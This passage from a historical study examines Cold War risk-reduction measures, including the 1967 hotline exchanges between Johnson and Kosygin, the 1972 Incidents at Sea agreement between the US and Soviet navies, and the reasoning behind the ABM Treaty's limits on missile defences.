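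One of the first American messages addressed the premier as "Comrade Kosygin", because American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts what to call him and typed the answer they got. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who helped to interpret the Soviet messages, told the story in the U.S. State Department's *245. Memorandum of Conversation*.

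The next morning Johnson used the line to deny Egypt's claim that American carrier aircraft had joined the Israeli attacks. He wrote in *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* that the Soviets could correct Cairo, "since you know where our carriers are." Soviet ships had been following the carriers since 2 June, so Kosygin did not have to rely on Johnson's word.

In the same message Johnson proposed a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took about eight hours to reply. By then the Soviet delegate in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko, had accepted a ceasefire with no mention of withdrawal. Kosygin could reach Johnson within minutes, but he seems to have had more trouble keeping up with Fedorenko. Thompson recalled that Kosygin now wanted to abandon this text, and that Washington would probably have agreed to the version with withdrawal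 if Moscow had accepted it in time. Johnson's evening message, *183. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, held the Soviets to the version Fedorenko had accepted.

### The attack on the Liberty

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that officials had first thought the attackers were probably Egyptian (*Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Jewish Virtual Library). The commander of the US Sixth Fleet ordered armed aircraft to launch from two carriers. Soviet or Egyptian observers could have mistaken these aircraft for the American intervention that Cairo had falsely alleged two days earlier.

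At 10:15 a.m. a State Department official called the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to explain the flight, and at 11:00 he called again to say the attackers were Israeli. Johnson sent his hotline message at 11:17, and it reached Moscow seven minutes later. He told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate and asked him to inform the "proper parties". Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow said that avoiding such misinterpretation was "one reason the link was created". Thompson thought the message made a big impression on the Russians.

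It was a good use of the line, but the American explanation was not quite true. The fleet's orders, which Jewish Virtual Library also reproduces, allowed the pilots to use force "including destruction" to protect the ship, though not to pursue anyone towards land. Those orders were in force when the official assured the chargé that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The fleet commander recalled the strike aircraft at 10:40, so the mission was already ending when Johnson described it at 11:17. The officials who drafted the message may not have known the pilots' orders, and Kosygin could not check the explanation. If the aircraft had fired on someone, he could reasonably have concluded that Johnson had lied to him.

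The telephone call to the chargé was also an hour quicker than the hotline. But the hotline put the explanation in writing before Kosygin himself, and his reply confirmed that Cairo had it too. About eleven hours before the attack, the Joint Chiefs had ordered the USS *Liberty* to stay 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war, but the order never reached the ship.

### Kosygin's warning of 10 June

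By 10 June Israel had defeated Egypt and Jordan and was pushing into Syria. Soviet leaders feared for the government in Damascus. The American and Soviet leaders exchanged six messages over three hours.

| Sent (Washington time) | From | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Unless Israel stops within hours, Moscow will take "necessary actions", including military ones; this could lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe" |
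| 9:39 | Johnson | Washington has pressed Israel overnight, and Israel believes the firing has stopped; he hopes Moscow is pressing Syria |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | This is wrong: Damascus reports an Israeli offensive towards the city |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Israel denies any advance on Damascus and will accept the UN's ceasefire arrangements; has Moscow pressed Syria? |
| 11:31 | Kosygin | Damascus reports that fighting continues near Quneitra; the two leaders should stay in touch |
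| 11:58 | Johnson | The fighting now appears to be ending |

When the first message came in, Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure it contained the words "including military". He would have had to rely on what an interpreter heard if the message had come by telephone. Johnson's advisers then debated whether Moscow was testing them or meant to send forces. Some worried that too polite an answer would look like retreat, but Johnson sent a calm reply.

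Johnson also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, after Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow at once. None of Johnson's messages mentioned the move, so Kosygin received this warning through his own navy while Johnson was reassuring him by teleprinter. This may have been shrewd, but it left Kosygin to guess what the ships were for, even though Johnson had used the line two days earlier to explain a much smaller movement of aircraft.

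Much of the exchange was a dispute over whether the firing had stopped. Israel told Washington that it had, Syria told Moscow that it had not, and the Americans had no way to reach Damascus. An American official warned the Israeli ambassador that the information had better be correct, "or our credibility with the Russians would suffer." Israel's acceptance of the UN arrangements, broadcast live on television from New York, settled the matter.

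It is hard to credit the hotline with the ceasefire. Kosygin's warning prompted a senior official to leave the Situation Room and press the Israeli ambassador again, but Washington had been pressing Israel since the previous night, and Soviet diplomats were making similar threats at the UN. The American ambassador in Israel reported that the Israelis had already decided to stop when his latest instructions arrived, partly because they could see how anxious Washington was. The hotline did spare both leaders a long wait. With the delays of 1962, Johnson would have faced a Soviet threat with a deadline of a few hours and no prospect of an answer before the deadline passed.

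Several days of contact did not create much confidence either. Later that month Kosygin came to New York for a UN session, and Rusk complained to senators that Kosygin had given no private notice of the visit.

Leaders used the line again during the India-Pakistan war of December 1971 and the Middle East war of October 1973. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, without effect. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, and under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* they kept the old circuits running until both sides were ready to give them up. In 1984 they added fax machines, which, as the Aerospace Corporation notes, could send maps and charts. Maps would have helped when the two leaders disagreed about where the Israeli army was.

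### Promising to warn

A notification duty requires a government to report certain events, whereas a hotline leaves each leader free to say nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the first such duty on 30 September 1971, in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually known as the Accidents Measures Agreement. According to FAS, a working group attached to the strategic arms talks drafted the agreement while another worked on the hotline.

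Three kinds of event require notice, in the summary by the disarmament network PNND:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon;
- the detection of unidentified objects by a missile warning system;
- a planned missile launch that will go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party.

The treaty's second heading also covers signs of interference with warning systems or their communications, but only if those signs could create a risk of nuclear war, which each government judges for itself. The treaty requires advance notice of planned launches and immediate notice of events under the other headings, with the hotline as the main channel for anything urgent.

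The last duty is the easiest to keep, because a government knows when it is going to launch a missile and loses little by saying so. The duties concerning accidents and false alarms are much harder to keep. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five incoming missiles from the United States, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. This seems to be the kind of event the drafters had in mind, yet the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War. To tell Washington, Moscow would have had to admit, during a very tense autumn, that it could not rely on its warning system.

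The false alarm was one of several scares that year which made both governments more interested in routine contact. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces how this interest led to the agreement of 15 September 1987. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted centres where officials could exchange warnings around the clock, deal with nuclear terrorism and discuss each side's nuclear plans. The agreement set up only a secure channel for notices that other treaties required. The American centre is in the State Department and its counterpart is in the defence ministry in Moscow. CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Soviets had insisted on the narrower version.

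The centres' narrow scope made them easy to run. Staff send notices in an agreed format, which is in effect approved in advance, so no minister has to decide whether to call. Staff also test the line with a human operator every two hours. The US centre exchanged about 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year.

One of the first agreements to use the centres was the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement of 31 May 1988. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. This closed a large gap in the 1971 agreement, which did not cover long-range tests unless they were fired toward the other country.

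Most of the later traffic came from New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which produced more than 25,000 notices. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the Americans received 891 notices under the treaty and sent 1,182, both more than the year before. Only 12 messages fell into the centre's service and miscellaneous category, which covers anything outside the usual treaties. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but the United States kept sending notices until June in the hope that Russia would return. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026) reported. A channel can stay open after the agreements that require its use have ended, but it then carries far fewer messages. In 2023 both governments were still committed to sending launch notices through the centres.

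On 11 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, sent word through the risk reduction centre that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In October 1973, the Soviet ambassador had learned of the same level of alert from the radio. Comparing the two episodes slightly overstates the value of the technology, because in 2001 the two governments were on good terms and the Americans had good reason to explain the alert.

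In January 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry, as Norway had promised, that they were about to launch a research rocket. The Russian government never passed the notice on to the crews of its warning system. When the crews detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the crews. That is plausible, since the centre belongs to the defence ministry, but it is still a guess that the ministry would have passed the notice on.

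### How a line fails

A leader who receives no answer cannot tell whether his rival is thinking, absent or refusing to talk. During the eight-hour gap on 6 June 1967, the Americans could only speculate. American officials have since had the same trouble with Chinese military lines. Frequent testing helps because if a test worked an hour ago, the silence is probably somebody's choice rather than a broken cable, and the caller can plan accordingly.

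Engineers cannot remove all of a hotline's delay. Some of the 1967 messages took one minute to arrive and one took 27, but translation and drafting often took longer than transmission. One participant remembered "drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts". Some of this delay is useful, since it gave Johnson's advisers time to discuss the tone of his reply on 10 June. A faster medium might have produced a worse answer.

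Governments can use a hotline to threaten as well as to reassure. Kosygin's warning of 10 June was at least clear and private, and it ended by asking for Johnson's views. But because both sides reserve the line for emergencies, a threat sent over it seems more serious, and if a government uses it to bluff, the other side will be less likely to believe its next message.

Doubt about who is sending a message is harder to resolve. Thompson recalled that the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine before they would start. Encryption could not confirm that he was there. Their concern was reasonable because a message sent in a leader's name may come from a committee, as the October 1973 reply in Nixon's name would show.

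### Are hotlines mostly symbolic?

A sceptic can make a good case from this record. The leaders made no substantive use of the line for almost four years. When they did, a telephone call to an embassy was quicker in the *Liberty* affair, and events elsewhere ended the fighting in Syria. US–Russian relations today seem to support the point, since keeping a line open evidently takes little effort and commits neither side to much. In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that the hotlines with Washington still worked, according to Москва 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают* (2026). In September its deputy minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the two countries had no dialogue on strategic stability, according to Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026).

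Statistics cannot settle the question. Rose Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who studied the risk reduction centres rather than the leaders' hotline, found little public evidence on whether the centres had prevented an accidental escalation. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no failures to compare with the successes, and the risk depends on what leaders perceive and intend. The number of notices shows that staff are busy but not that anyone is safer. Even so, the two conclude that the centres have been effective in minimising misunderstanding. Their account is sympathetic, since Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START and the director of the US centre supplied the figures, but they are candid about its limits.

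Hotlines have not been proven to prevent wars, but there is better evidence that they let a government explain a military movement while its rival is still deciding what it means. The *Liberty* message did this, despite its inaccuracies, and so did the message about the alert in 2001. Both relied on equipment installed and tested years earlier, as well as on goodwill.

Ordinary evidence can show how well such a line works. Operators' logs record whether tests get answers at night and on holidays. Exercises can measure how long a message takes to reach someone with authority to act on it, which is the step where the Norwegian notice failed. After a real crisis, it is most informative to compare when forces moved with when the other side received an explanation. On 8 June 1967, the Soviet chargé heard about the aircraft roughly half an hour after the fleet commander had ordered his pilots to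 use force if necessary. On 10 June, Kosygin received no explanation of the fleet's movement.

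## Writing rules for forces that meet: the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

When two warships are on a collision course, their captains may have a minute or two to get out of each other's way, which is too little time to use even a fast hotline. They need rules that both have learned beforehand. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such rules on 25 May 1972, four days before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles. The Incidents at Sea agreement set out how captains and pilots should behave when they met on or over the high seas, meaning waters outside any country's territory. It did not limit how many ships either side had.

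### Collisions, close passes and mock attacks

Until the 1960s the Soviet navy mostly guarded its own coasts. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov then built it into an ocean-going fleet, and its ships and aircraft began to meet American ones all over the world. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) describes these often hostile meetings, in which captains manoeuvred so close that the other ship had to swerve and pilots "buzzed" ships by flying low over them. Crews aimed guns and missile launchers at each other or shone searchlights onto the other ship's bridge.

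Much of this had a purpose. Crews who followed an opponent closely learned how well it could fight, and a mock attack made a threat without words. But captains had also long acted on their own judgement, so the other government could not easily tell whether an incident reflected policy or one officer's bad temper.

In May 1967, less than a month before Kosygin first used the hotline, the American destroyer USS *Walker* was trying to stop Soviet warships from interfering with a carrier in the Sea of Japan. Soviet and American ships collided on two consecutive days. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, notes that the collisions caused only dents and damaged guardrails, and thinks they were probably accidents, because many Soviet captains had little experience of handling ships at close quarters. But Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives,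 said that future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Gorshkov answered that it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships began "shooting at each other when they collide".

A year later a Soviet bomber made a low pass over the carrier USS *Essex* in the North Sea, turned to make another and flew into the water, killing its entire crew. The pilot had flown too low, but an officer in Moscow could easily have mistaken the crash for a shootdown by the carrier.

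The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Delegations of mostly naval officers met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, who led the American side, signed the agreement as secretary of the navy, alongside Gorshkov. Warner was later one of the two senators who pressed for nuclear risk reduction centres.

### What the two navies promised

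The agreement has ten short articles. The first defines its terms, and the eighth sets a three-year term that renews automatically unless one side gives notice. The remaining eight contain the duties.

| Article | What each navy promised |
| --- | --- |
| II | To follow the international "Rules of the Road", the traffic rules that already applied to all ships |
| III | To stay well clear of the other's ships and formations, watch from a safe distance, and use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby or exercising with submarines; not to aim weapons in mock attacks, launch objects towards the other's ships or light up their bridges |
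| IV | To approach ships and aircraft with great caution; no mock attacks from the air, aerobatics over ships or dropping of hazardous objects near them |
| V | To signal before launching or landing aircraft, and to show lights when flying at night where feasible |
| VI | To give three to five days' notice, as a rule, of exercises or other actions that endanger ships or aircraft |
| VII | To exchange information on collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals |
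| IX | To meet every year to review how the agreement is working |
| X | To set up a committee to study whether fixed minimum distances would be practical |

The agreement's wording is mostly general. For instance, ships conducting surveillance must avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). Most captains would know what this meant, though two might disagree about a particular case.

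The ban on mock attacks prevents accidents and also makes real threats easier to recognize. If crews point missile launchers at each other every week for practice, a captain can't tell whether one pointed at him is a threat. Once they stop, a pointed launcher is a real warning. But a careless crew that breaks the ban in a crisis will look more threatening than it would have in 1967, before the ban existed.

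The 1972 rules would have forbidden most of what Arkhipov said happened on the night in 1962 when the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced near Cuba, but they would have helped little during the hunt beforehand, while the submarine was underwater.

The duties in Articles VII and IX complemented each other. A navy sent any complaint to the other side's attaché well before the yearly meeting, so that the accused navy had time to investigate. At the meeting, officers could compare photographs, videotapes, charts and ships' logs. According to Chai, the side at fault usually admitted it and corrected the problem. The two governments had not discussed verification when they negotiated the agreement, but collisions and low passes are easy to see, and the affected crew usually has a camera to record them.

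The first review opened in Washington in May 1973. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed its connection in New York, and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was. His American counterpart, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, replied that his people had not finished searching it. Weinel never understood why he said this, but Alekseyev took it as candour and praised Weinel's honesty around Washington. The naval historian David Winkler tells the story in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The meeting also produced a protocol, signed on 22 May, in which each navy promised not to make mock attacks on the other country's non-military ships.

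### What they left out

The agreement contains no rules for submarines that meet under water. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the omission to American insistence. This is probably because submarines depend on staying hidden, which a captain cannot do if he has to signal his position or keep a set distance. American submarines were also following Soviet ones, and the US Navy did not want to stop. The agreement therefore left out some of the most dangerous encounters, since neither crew can see the other and many of the submarines carried nuclear weapons. In March 1984 a Soviet submarine ran into the American carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*.

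The agreement also did not set a minimum distance between ships or aircraft. The Soviets wanted one, but the Americans refused. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the two sides reached an agreement only because Moscow gave way, on the promise that they could return to the question. Article X assigned the question to a committee, which never settled it.

A fixed distance makes violations easy to judge, but it also gives every warship a moving zone that others may not enter. A navy that values freedom of the seas and relies on close surveillance will dislike that. A pilot might also treat the limit as permission to fly right up to it. The American position seems reasonable for 1972, when distances at sea were often estimated. Moss, the historian who wrote the Naval Institute article, thinks that radar, satellite navigation and better cameras have since weakened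 it. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at a height of 300 feet and more than 500 knots. Whether that showed enough caution is open to argument, but it would clearly have broken a 500-yard limit. American captains have a duty to defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent", and Moss asks when a pass like this one amounts to such intent.

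### Counting incidents

The most familiar figures come from Sean Lynn-Jones, an American scholar who published a study of the agreement in 1985. As Chai reports them, there were more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s, while the navy secretary, John Lehman, counted about 40 potentially dangerous incidents between June 1982 and June 1983. Lehman credited the agreement with the fall, and FAS quotes him saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

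The figures are weak evidence for so large a fall, from 100 to 40. A "serious" incident and a "potentially dangerous" one may differ. The later figure covers a single year and comes from the head of one of the two navies, who knew only what American crews had reported. Winkler's book gives reason to doubt the earlier figure. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, he lists some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972, or about nine a year. Three years at more than 100 would exceed his entire list. Winkler presumably chose well-documented encounters, while the yearly figure includes many that were not, but in that case nobody can say how the two sets of criteria compare.

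The counts also don't account for how often the fleets met. A fall from 100 incidents to 40 would mean an 80% drop in incidents per meeting if the fleets met twice as often in 1982 as in 1968, but only a 20% drop if they met half as often. Judging the rules of conduct properly would require the number of incidents per thousand hours that ships spent near each other, with both navies using the same definitions. The navies may have had the data for this in their logs.

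Still, Winkler also found a substantial fall in incidents, and an Air University review of his book describes the decline in both number and severity as dramatic. Two researchers working from different records are unlikely to both be wrong about the direction, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

### The agreement or détente?

The number of incidents might have fallen even without the agreement. It was one of nearly a dozen that the superpowers signed at the Moscow summit, and governments that want better relations can simply order their captains to avoid confrontations. American involvement in the Vietnam War, which had brought the fleets together in Asian waters, was ending, and Soviet officers were getting better at handling ships.

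If détente was responsible for better conduct at sea, conduct should have worsened when détente ended. It seemed to be worsening in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Americans had sent the USS *Harlan County* to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. They alleged six violations around the ship between 11 and 18 April, and two further incidents before the end of the month. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the yearly review, which was due to open in Moscow on 12 May.

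Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against postponing the review. Cifrino warned that the Soviets might use a postponement to claim that Washington had broken the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. Cifrino also argued that recent violations were a reason to hold the review, since its purpose was to deal with them. The American delegation went but declined the usual excursions. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

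The reviews of 1981 to 1983 were cordial, even though Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger barred the 1982 delegation from spending a night outside Moscow. Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment seemed to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". In return, American pilots changed how they approached Soviet bombers that came out to meet US exercises. Good relations between the governments don't seem to explain either change, since relations were poor at the time.

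A harder test came after 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean airliner KAL 007 near the island of Sakhalin. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage, and the US Navy protested through the channel the agreement provided. Winkler quotes Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, as saying that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and that the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review, American delegates found the Soviets anxious to make amends.

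Almost all of this evidence comes from American officers who were proud of the arrangement. It also shows that bad relations affected Soviet behaviour for at least some weeks in 1980 and 1983. But Lehman's count of 40 comes from one of the coldest years of the Cold War, which is hard to explain if détente caused the fall. More experienced captains could still explain it, and a comparison with Britain, which had no such agreement with Moscow until 1986, would help to test this. If Soviet captains had become just as careful around British ships by then, the agreement deserves less of the credit.

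### The Mediterranean in October 1973

The agreement was seventeen months old when the Arab–Israeli war brought the two fleets together in the eastern Mediterranean. By the end of October the Soviet squadron had more than 90 vessels there, including submarines and supply ships, and the American Sixth Fleet had about 60. Soviet ships armed with missiles followed the American carriers, because in a war with the United States their best chance was to hit a carrier before it launched its aircraft. American ships and planes tracked the Soviet ships so they could sink them first.

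The situation had very little crisis stability, since whichever side fired first stood to gain a great deal. Elmo Zumwalt, then head of the US Navy, later wrote that he doubted its major units had been in a tenser situation since the Second World War. The nuclear alert of 24 October made matters worse. In the days that followed, Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on the American carrier groups. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement's ban on mock attacks, unless the ban covers only weapons that a crew visibly aims.

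Nobody fired, and *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, calls the war the agreement's first major test and says the agreement passed. This seems right if the test was whether captains could operate in crowded waters without starting a fight by accident. They had recent rules and a common set of signals, and their admirals had met in Washington only five months earlier. But both governments badly wanted to avoid a war with each other, and that alone might have kept the captains careful. The agreement did nothing about the ships' positions, so a captain who followed every rule could still have a carrier within range of his missiles and reason to fear losing them if he waited to fire.

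### Collisions in the Black Sea, 1988

On 12 February 1988, two American warships, the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron*, sailed through Soviet territorial waters off the Crimean Peninsula to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's territorial waters if they do the country no harm. The Soviet Union rejected the American interpretation of that right. After warning the ships by radio, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them, causing little damage.

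Unlike the collisions of 1967, these resulted from policy on both sides. Since 1979 the United States had been sending ships to challenge coastal claims it considered excessive, under its Freedom of Navigation programme, and Soviet commanders had orders to stop the ships. The Incidents at Sea agreement applied only on the high seas, so it did not cover this encounter.

Griffiths nevertheless thinks it an excellent example of how the arrangement worked. The captains could talk to each other, each understood what the other's government was trying to say, and nobody mistook the bumping for the start of a battle. Four months later the admirals discussed it frankly at their yearly review, and their recommendations helped produce a joint statement in 1989 on what innocent passage allows. He is persuasive about the aftermath, but it is a stretch to count the collision itself as a success, because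 a deliberate collision between large ships can easily do more damage than anyone intended.

On 12 June 1989 the heads of the two countries' armed forces extended this approach beyond the sea, signing an agreement in Moscow that covered troops, ships and aircraft operating near each other in peacetime. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) deals with four dangers: straying into the other's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other's forces in areas that both had marked for special caution, and interfering with the networks that control those forces. It also lists radio frequencies and phrases for making contact, and provides for a joint military commission to meet at least once a year.

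The rules on straying fit cases like that of Captain Maultsby, whose U-2 wandered over Soviet territory in October 1962. They require a pilot who knows he may have crossed the border to keep trying to contact the other side, which must give him instructions and whatever help it can. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1990, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, and the Cold War ended before a crisis tested it.

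### Why it lasted

The 1972 agreement outlived the Soviet Union. American and Russian officers met in Moscow in July 2018 for their yearly review of it, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements that Moscow signed with eleven other NATO members, from Britain in 1986 to Turkey in 2004.

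Participants and historians give much the same reasons why the agreement has lasted. Both navies gained from it, because warships are few and expensive and neither wanted to lose one in a collision. The rules mostly built on existing sea law, so staff could turn them into orders without much argument. The reviews were run by naval officers rather than diplomats, who shared a profession and much of its vocabulary. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on several US delegations, thought the Soviet navy also valued the agreement because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services, a distinction the Americans did not much need.

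The agreement also had a low profile. It was not a treaty in the American constitutional sense, so the Senate never debated it, and the delegates met in private. This probably made it easier to admit fault. It also explains why the evidence is so thin, since the navies did not make their complaints public.

Studying one success can't show which of the suggested reasons for it mattered. Officers also run the maritime safety talks that the United States and China began in 1998, but Griffiths found no sign that the talks helped when an American and a Chinese aircraft collided three years later. His comparison suggests that officers need agreed rules and a habit of frank review as well as meetings.

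### Do safer encounters invite more of them?

Rules that make close contact safer could encourage governments to seek more of it, because an admiral who trusts the other side's captains not to panic can send ships to places he might otherwise have avoided. The history offers some support for this. *Cold War at sea* describes several quiet years after 1972, followed by changes in American policy and strategy that brought the fleets into greater contact. Lehman, who praised the agreement, was also among the chief advocates of sending the US Navy closer to Soviet waters.

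To sustain the objection, a critic would have to show that officials sent ships closer because the rules had made it safer, but officials had other motives. The Freedom of Navigation programme grew out of a legal dispute over coastal waters, where the 1972 rules did not apply, and contact had grown throughout the 1960s, before the rules existed. Lehman's figures, though flawed, are also some evidence against the objection. They are totals, so they already include the effect of any extra contact, and by 1983 the total was apparently well below its earlier level.

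The objection is stronger when governments mean to provoke. Both navies used close encounters to send threats and collect intelligence, and the agreement let them continue at less risk. Griffiths sees this as a merit, since a government determined to send a hostile message should at least be able to send it clearly and without killing anyone. That defence is fair as long as both governments want the encounter to go no further. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) expected close tracking between warships to increase and found it unclear how well existing arrangements would cope.

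## Limiting weapons that reward striking first: the ABM Treaty

The Incidents at Sea agreement did nothing about the weapons that gave captains in the Mediterranean a reason to fire first in October 1973. Nuclear forces posed the same problem on a much larger scale. Nixon and Brezhnev had tried to reduce it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed on 26 May 1972, three days before the Basic Principles. The treaty limited interceptors, which are missiles that destroy other missiles in flight, and so committed both governments to leaving most of their people undefended against a nuclear attack.

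### How a shield can make a crisis worse

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 long-range missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would leave the other with 150. To be this effective, the attacker's missiles would each need to carry several warheads. If neither side has a defence, the victim fires its 150 missiles and they all arrive. Those 150 would ruin a country about as thoroughly as 1,000 would, so the attacker gains nothing by going first. This is mutual vulnerability, in which each side could still devastate the other after being attacked.

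Suppose each side also has 200 interceptors that never miss. A full attack still gets 800 missiles through, which we can assume is enough to leave the victim with the same 150. But when the victim fires those back, the attacker's interceptors stop all of them. The side that strikes first is therefore unharmed, while the side that waits loses everything. This would put the threshold for striking at zero in the earlier calculation about pre-emption.

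Real interceptors sometimes miss, so let *r* be the chance that each one works. Against a full attack, 200 interceptors stop 200 × *r* missiles on average. Against a retaliation of 150 missiles, the defender can aim two interceptors at each of 50 missiles and one at each of the other 100, so on average 100 × (1 − *r*) + 50 × (1 − *r*)² get through.

| Reliability of each interceptor | Missiles that get through in a full attack of 1,000 | Missiles that get through in a retaliation of 150 |
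| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 800 | 0 |
| 90% | 820 | 10 or 11 |
| 50% | 900 | about 63 |
| 20% | 960 | 112 |
| No defence | 1,000 | 150 |

Interceptors that work half the time reduce a full attack by 10% and a weakened retaliation by 58%, so they help a country much more if it strikes first. The 63 retaliating missiles that got through would still ruin the attacker, so a mediocre shield should not tempt a sane leader to strike. But if only ten would get through, a leader who felt sure that the alternative was being hit by 820 might be tempted.

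Nobody would know the true value of *r* before a war. The owner's generals would worry that it was low, while the rival's would have to plan as if it were high. In the example, a rival could cancel 200 perfect interceptors by building 200 more missiles, but those missiles would also strengthen its own first strike, and the other side would want to respond.

The example leaves out submarines, which are hard to find, so a real victim in 1972 would have kept far more than 150 missiles. It also assumes that the interceptors protect cities. Interceptors that can protect only missile silos have the opposite effect, because they leave the victim with more missiles to fire back and don't protect the attacker's cities.

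### Persuading Moscow, then Washington

American officials reached this view before Soviet ones did. In the mid-1960s the US Army wanted to build a missile defence called Nike-X. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* lists the reasons the question had become urgent, including a Soviet defence under construction around Moscow and China's progress with nuclear missiles. McNamara still opposed Nike-X. According to the State Department's history of the debate, he argued that the Soviet Union would add just enough missiles to overwhelm it, so the United States would have spent billions for no real increase in protection.

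When Kosygin came to the United States after the Six-Day War of 1967, Johnson met him at Glassboro, New Jersey, and tried to persuade him that missile defences would set off a race in offensive missiles. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Johnson failed and that McNamara then explained the reasoning at length. Kosygin, who had already said in public that a defensive system saves lives, understandably found the American position strange.

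That September, McNamara warned in a speech that a heavy American missile defence would give the Soviets a strong motive to offset it with more missiles (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In the same speech he announced a light defence, mainly against China. He had lost part of the argument at home, where it was hard to tell voters that the Soviets would have a missile defence and they would not.

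Within five years, both governments had come to accept limits on missile defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, says the Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that a defence against a large Soviet attack was infeasible, and that talks could do more to reduce Soviet incentives to strike first or build more missiles. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

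### What the treaty allowed

Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) forbids either country to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles, or even to build a "base" for such a defence. This leaves both countries vulnerable to each other's missiles, although the treaty never uses the words "mutual vulnerability". Its preamble says only that limits on missile defences would help to curb the arms race and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

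Article III made two small exceptions, letting each country defend one area around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 interceptors. Defending a capital gives leaders some protection against a small surprise attack, and defending silos helps a country to retaliate. Two years later a protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, as NTI, an American research organisation, notes. The United States kept its site among the silos of North Dakota but closed it in 1976, within months of completing it.

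The treaty also banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Either country could have expanded any of these into a nationwide defence without a visible construction site.

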